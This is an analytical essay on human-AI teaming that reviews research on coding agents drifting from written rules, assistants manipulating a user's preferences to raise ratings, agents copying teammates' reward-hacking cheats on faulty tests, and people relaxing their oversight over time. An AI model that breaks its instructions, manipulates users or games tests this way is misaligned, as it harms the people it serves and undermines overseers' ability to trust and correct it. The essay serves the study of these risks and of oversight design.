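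A rule protects much less if it is only text that a language model reads. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written rule and a series of 12 requests. One rule was to skip a repeated security check to save time, while the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

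Many owners would be glad that the agent erred towards security. But anyone who can edit the comments could use the same method to override legitimate instructions. Drift also made another model, Grok Code Fast 1, less cautious: comments about lost accuracy led it to export user records without anonymising them, against its instructions. None of these models was learning between requests. A program that blocked the export of records containing names would have prevented this violation, whatever the model had read.

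The remaining option is to limit *exploration*, the process by which a learning system tries new behaviour. A limit might let the planner raise the salt in its recipes by no more than 0.1 grams a week. Each change would be too small to notice, but after a year the increase could exceed 5 grams. Measuring the limit from the original recipes would prevent this, but the planner then couldn't adapt much even if the family had good reason to change its diet. A tight limit also stops the system from discovering better behaviour outside it.

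An enforced rule seems the best of the three for a limit as important as salt in a heart patient's food, because people have to change it deliberately. The planner can then learn everything else from the family's reactions. Somebody still has to decide which goals the system may learn to change, so the tension that Akata and colleagues describe remains. The family's praise could be evidence of a new goal, or it could lead the planner to drop an old goal that still matters, and the ratings look the same in both cases.

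### When the person changes

In the assistance games described earlier, what a person wants, θ, is hidden from the assistant but stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) lets θ change over time, including in response to the assistant's actions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same dinner can earn different scores before and after someone changes her mind. Developers then have to specify which version of her preferences determines the score.

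In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She rates a healthy dinner at 4 and a fast-food dinner at −5. The assistant could serve healthy food for ten evenings, or it could serve fast food and soothe her worries about it. After two evenings of fast food and reassurance, she would rate fast food at 8 and healthy food at 1.

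| Who scores the dinners | Ten healthy dinners | Ten fast-food dinners, with soothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice on each evening | 40 | 54 |
| Alice as she was at the start | 40 | −50 |
| Alice as she is at the end | 40 | 80 |

An assistant that learns from nightly ratings scores 54 by changing Alice and 40 by doing what she asked. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, so the assistant can learn to manipulate her without planning to. Asking her more often whether she is happy would not expose the problem, because she is happy after the second evening.

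The length of the relationship matters too. With these numbers, changing Alice is worthwhile for the assistant only if it optimises over at least seven evenings. A long partnership, which the hybrid intelligence programme aims for, therefore gives a system more time to benefit from influencing the user. But Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon is not a reliable remedy. A system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, whereas one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait loses the user's trust.

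Existing systems already depend on a choice about who does the scoring, though it usually goes unstated. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks count each reaction as it happens. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to letting the person score everything at the end, which gives a system an even stronger incentive to change that person. The flattering chatbots described earlier, which left people more convinced that they were right, suggest that this kind of influence is possible in practice.

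Judging the outcome by Alice's original preferences gives the right answer here, but it can fail in other cases. If she had started out loving fast food and later resolved to eat better, an assistant serving her original tastes would have had a reason to talk her out of it. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him to write while he was miserable.

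They consider five other rules:

| Whose preferences count | How the rule can fail |
| --- | --- |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | It gives up on helping her to improve on them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Her current ones, provided that the AI doesn't alter how they develop | It may leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| Her current ones, ignoring the future | It makes the AI less useful and still permits clickbait |
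| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still change her |
| All of them, so the AI acts only if every version of her prefers this to its doing nothing | It can forbid any action at all |

The last rule works well for Alice if doing nothing is worth 0 to both versions of her. Healthy dinners are worth 40 to the original Alice and would be worth 10 to the changed one, so they pass, while fast food fails. But if the changed Alice would rate healthy dinners at −1 instead of 1, neither plan would pass, and the assistant couldn't help her with dinner.

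More data about Alice would not show whether the assistant's influence on her was legitimate, because influence that most people welcome can produce the same ratings. A boy might hate his first two violin lessons and love the next eight. If his ratings match Alice's, the ratings alone don't distinguish a good teacher from an assistant that talks a sick woman into eating fast food. Someone has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate. A developer who declines to judge still makes that choice implicitly by training the system on a particular person's ratings from a particular time.

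People in a hybrid team can correct an assistant that has forgotten what they wanted, but they can't reliably correct one that has changed what they want. Alice would be better protected if the assistant kept her original request, showed it to her before acting against it, and perhaps asked someone she had named in advance, such as her doctor. This would give extra weight to her earlier self, but she would have chosen it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should let people express preferences about being influenced, which their own model captures only indirectly. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

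### When a teammate cheats

Other agents can also lead a system to depart from its instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work.

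Only 7% of GPT-5.6-Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

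Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped later agents from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Any cheat that works, accepted or not, also shows the next agent how to pass a test that honest code can't.

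Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted.

The habit could also carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record was also empty, 32% did. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. That is a good reason to start a new conversation after an incident, though agents that inherit the shared record would still see the cheat.

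All the teammates in these experiments were AI agents, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages can't be applied to teams that include people. A person's warning or approval might influence an agent more than another agent's would, because developers train models to follow people's instructions. Reviewers at the software company described in the previous section often approved changes without comment. If one of those approvals let a cheat through, and later agents treated it as permission to cheat, the reviewer's mistake could affect many later changes.

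It is also unknown whether agents would copy a human colleague's shortcut, or whether people would copy an agent's. Researchers could begin to find out by keeping Vaid's problems and replacing some of the agents with people. Until then, mixed teams have reason to check work before marking it as accepted, which Vaid recommends doing with hidden tests. They also have reason to keep rejected cheats out of the files their agents read, though Vaid has not yet tested whether removing these cheats stops them from spreading.

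## Does assistance turn into delegation over time?

Checks protect a team only while people keep making them. Suppose the pharmaceutical scientist has her assistant show her every email before it goes out. After approving 300 without changes, she may well tell it to stop asking. The assistant then handles her correspondence alone, even though nobody has redesigned it and its developers can still call it a collaborator.

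### How approval habits change

The best data on this habit come from programmers who use Claude Code. By default, the user has to approve each action, but she can switch to automatic approval. In a study by Anthropic, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, Blockchain News reports.

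Growing trust is probably not the whole explanation. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, notes that some users may just be changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who dislike delegating may also quit long before session 750, which would leave a more trusting group.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who has stopped approving each action can no longer refuse a bad one when it is proposed, and has to notice the problem and interrupt instead. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each prompt led to about ten actions on average. At that rate, an experienced user would interrupt roughly once in every 110 actions. That is a much looser check than reading every action, though people who approve that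 many actions in a row may not be reading them either.

People who understand a task well can sensibly delegate more of it to an agent and get better results. Anthropic had Claude rate how well users understood their tasks, and experts' prompts led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. Sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 28–33% of the time for users rated intermediate or better and 15% of the time for novices. But users made only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and it is less clear how someone who starts out leaving most of those decisions to an agent would become an expert.

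### Does AI help stop people learning?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises using Trio. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%). It was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill that someone supervising an AI programmer needs most. It was probably widest there because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

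How people used the assistant mattered a great deal:

| What participants did | Number of people | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
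| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who scored well may have been more curious. The second row is the closest example of assistance turning into delegation, and those four people made the change within 35 minutes. The quiz came straight after the exercises, so it didn't measure what anyone would know a year later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because the effort of composing a question may itself help people learn.

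Larger studies also suggest that how people use AI matters. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a programming practice site that does not enforce any limit on AI. Yao linked these users to the entrants of two contests that forbid AI and supervise people in person. The patterns are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice. Both groups can produce the same work when AI is available, so an employer who sees only the finished program may not know which kind of user she has hired.

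Convenience seems to encourage the less useful kind of assistance. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option to ask it for help, then without it again. They asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse in the final round. The people who asked may have found the puzzles harder from the start, although the researchers could use the first round to compare starting levels.

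AI can also bring new skills within reach. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9% of whom described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Some said they had learned new skills. These are self-reports, and participants in a study like Shen and Tamkin's might also feel they had mastered a library and then do poorly on the quiz.

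A company can lose its overseers without any employee becoming less skilled. Wu and colleagues point out that the easiest tasks to hand over are frequent, procedural and easy to check, and that junior staff develop their judgement on these same tasks. A workflow can therefore have competent reviewers on the day it starts and none ten years later, after the original reviewers have retired. They recommend giving people enough real review work, including exposure to AI failures, to maintain their skill, though this uses up some of the time the AI saved.

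### Handing over judgements as well as tasks

Some people ask AI to decide what they should think or do about their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants if she has GPS.

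A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming that the government was plotting against them. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were even rarer.

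Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%). In some conversations, people asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later returned to express regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Clear signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs or sent messages they regretted were very rare, but people who never return to the chat leave no such signs.

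Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had sent messages they regretted, but above average when users had come to believe something false. Training on these ratings would reward the harm that users are least likely to notice. Anthropic's own reward model did better than the raw ratings suggest. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.

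In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

This is weaker evidence of growing dependence than it first appears. Within a single conversation, people who handed over decisions mostly kept doing so at a steady rate, whereas false beliefs tended to escalate. The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone who has an AI write one difficult message in January has it write all of them by June.

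### How a group stops checking

Even people who want to keep checking an AI's work may find that it puts them at a disadvantage. Hila models this *delegation-verification dilemma* with five strategies, which the pharmaceutical scientist could use as follows:

- *Reflective augmentation*: she treats the assistant's conclusion as a challenge, looks for counterexamples, and accepts it only once she can reconstruct the argument herself.
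- *Collaborative synthesis*: she sets the aims and limits, and they revise a draft together.
- *Supervisory verification*: the assistant writes the report, and she checks its facts and sources before using it.
- *Selective offloading*: she chooses among the other approaches according to what an error would cost.
- *Instrumental delegation*: she uses the report as it is unless an error is obvious.

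In the model, people change strategy in response to how competent the AI seems, how noticeable its errors are and how much work it takes to check them. Fluent, mostly correct output raises trust and hides the remaining errors, so people who care mainly about getting a lot done tend to settle on instrumental delegation. People who care more about understanding may delegate more as their trust rises, then pull back when they find mistakes.

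The problem starts when people depend on each other's work. Hila describes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Hila ranks the payoffs but gives no numbers, so suppose two scientists share a database of findings written by AI. Checking an entry takes three hours and saves each of them two hours of trouble later. The table shows one scientist's net gain in hours.

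| | Her colleague checks | Her colleague doesn't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She checks** | +1 | −1 |
| **She doesn't check** | +2 | 0 |

She saves an hour by not checking, whatever her colleague does. If both of them reason this way, they end up with 0 instead of +1. More time is wasted in a larger group. With 100 people using the database, one check would save 200 hours in total but still take the person who made it more time than it saved her.

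Hila also explains why people might keep delegating as results get worse. The value of delegating to each person is:

U = P/C + rn

P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is what each of them gains when one more person delegates, for instance because their files and deadlines fit together. Suppose C is 2 and r is 0.1. If ten people delegate and quality is 10, the attractiveness of delegating, U, is 10/2 + 0.1 × 10 = 6. If 50 people delegate and quality falls to 6, U is 6/2 + 0.1 × 50 = 8. Delegating has become more attractive even though the results are much worse, which Hila calls *sociotechnical lock-in*.

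The model isn't based on data, and its conclusion depends on who has to correct mistakes. If the laboratory makes whoever entered a bad finding spend two extra hours correcting it, and checking avoids those hours, the bottom row of the table falls to 0 and −2, and checking becomes the better choice in both columns. Hila likewise expects rules about audits and sources to help, and thinks a stubborn minority who keep checking may prevent the practice from disappearing. Managers can also cause checking to decline when their staff face no such dilemma. At the software company described earlier, human review became less common after the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output.

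### Tools and agents

Some researchers have hoped to prevent this slide by building AI that can't act on its own. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished a *tool* from an *agent*. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with alternatives and likely consequences. Google Maps, for example, finds a route but does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought researchers worried about dangerous agents had paid too little attention to building tools instead.

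The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would tend to become agents because agents are more useful. Agents have an economic advantage, since a trading program that waits for a person's approval will lose to one that doesn't. Branwen argued that they would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will learn more than one that passively receives information. Keeping a system passive would therefore make it slower and worse at giving advice.

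Events have mostly matched Gwern's prediction. Language models began as text predictors, and developers gave them browsers, memory and email accounts because customers wanted more than text. A user who turns on automatic approval makes the same change on a small scale.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a different defence in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very advanced AI could take the form of many *services*, each with a bounded task, time and resources. One service might design a bridge, another might check the design, and others might develop new services. Together, services could automate even AI research without a single system that pursues its own long-term goals. Services can take actions and gather data, so the proposal answers part of Gwern's case. But somebody has to connect the services. If that takes effort, customers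 will pay for software that does it, and software that chooses and directs services towards a distant goal is hard to distinguish from the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that people do not have to choose between automation and control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes his ideal of a "supertool" that offers a great deal of both. A digital camera, for example, handles light and focus but lets the photographer decide what to shoot. This works well partly because the photographer can see immediately whether the picture is good and take another if it isn't. The head of an automated laboratory, however, may wait months to learn that an early choice was wrong.

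### The incentive to replace people

Companies can also prefer replacement when augmentation would create more value. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to imitate human work. Matching human performance gives researchers a clear target. Replacing workers cuts employers' wage bills, and US tax law encourages it by taxing labour more heavily than capital. Workers whom AI augments can bargain for a share of the gains because employers still need them. If AI replaces them, they lose that power, and the trap is that they may then also lack the political influence to change course.

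Brynjolfsson adds that imitating human work puts a low limit on what machines can achieve. If machines had automated every job in ancient Greece, pottery and tunics would have become very cheap, but nobody would have had vaccines or aeroplanes.

In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out that automating one person's skill can augment someone else. Navigation apps replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which let many other people drive for a living. So taxing automation might also hold back workers who would benefit from it. Their argument weakens the case for judging a technology by whether it imitates people, but it is little reassurance if AI can eventually do the newcomers' jobs too.

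### Restricting autonomy by law or design

Good intentions may not be enough if the incentives favour agents. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes legal limits. Aguirre sees the danger in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would still allow powerful systems that lack at least one of these. The proposals include caps on computing power of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Developers of systems that combine all three would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

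Liability would directly address the weakness in Hila's dilemma by making the people who skip checks pay for the results. The caps are less precise, because better software can make a model more autonomous without more computing power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly to policies that limit who can build powerful AI. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce as the technology spreads, and that they concentrate it in a few companies, which makes society more fragile. They prefer to strengthen defences against misuse and accidents.

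In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose restricting autonomy by design. Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It would not be rewarded for pleasing anyone. It could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before the pharmaceutical assistant sent an email, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and separate software would block the email if that probability exceeded a limit set by people.

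Such a system would suit the hybrid intelligence programme fairly well as a partner, since people would still choose the goals and take the actions. The main difficulty is Gwern's argument that someone could repeatedly ask the system which action would best achieve a goal and have a simple program carry out each answer, making the predictor part of an agent. A passive design can make an accident less likely, but keeping the system passive also requires controlling what users and other companies attach to it.

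### Losing influence to obedient systems

All these proposals aim to keep AI under somebody's control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. If AI does the work, the institutions no longer need people, and most of the deliberate methods lose force too, as when a strike achieves little against a company that has no staff.

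Each step toward delegation can be sensible for whoever takes it. Suppose one pharmaceutical company replaces its scientists with obedient AI and brings out drugs faster. Its competitors have to follow or lose their investors, and a company that insists on careful human oversight falls behind. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to listen to citizens who no longer pay much tax. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable for a while as their influence shrinks, but could eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food.

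Hybrid intelligence may be a stage in this process rather than a way to avoid it. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams have left the judgement to the AI, the teams could take over important work while acting on human values less and less.

One objection is that the owner of an obedient system can tell it to stop. If owners remain in charge, the result is better described as a few people gaining power over everyone else, which is an alarming but familiar problem. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would push owners to hand over decisions too, because AI would make those decisions faster and better. That pressure is plausible for a company's purchasing, but less so for a government's decision to abolish elections. Obedient AI could also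 help citizens notice what was happening and negotiate limits.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and they contain little about conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval well before AI displaces everyone.

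This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a weaker reason to be confident that they would keep it, because opposition can lose. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in and attachment to AI, both of which could speed up disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think people would not necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Apparent prosperity could hide their loss of economic power, and pressure to replace people in the economy would spread to governments and culture. The disagreement is mostly about whether people would notice and organise while they still could, and neither paper has a way to measure that.

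### What one programme can change

The hybrid intelligence programme, a Dutch research consortium, can design its own systems to discourage users from gradually delegating more. An assistant could withhold code until the user has tried to write it, or return control to the user after a fixed number of automatic approvals. But the consortium can't stop other developers from offering a version without these inconveniences, which many users would prefer.

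Kulveit and colleagues, in their paper on evaluating AI with people, suggest a first test that any developer could run using real bugs in open-source software. It compares people alone, AI alone, people and AI working at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. It also measures how well the participants solve new problems unaided before and after. From those last scores, a company could learn whether its product was weakening the skills of its customers' staff, which a customer might want to know before buying. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they used to detect disempowerment, so other companies can look for it in their own chats.

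Developers can adopt these methods without adopting the aim behind them. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to publish detailed records of people and AI working together, including the failures, to help build better AI partners. A company could use the same records to find out which human corrections its agents still need, and train the agents to do without them.
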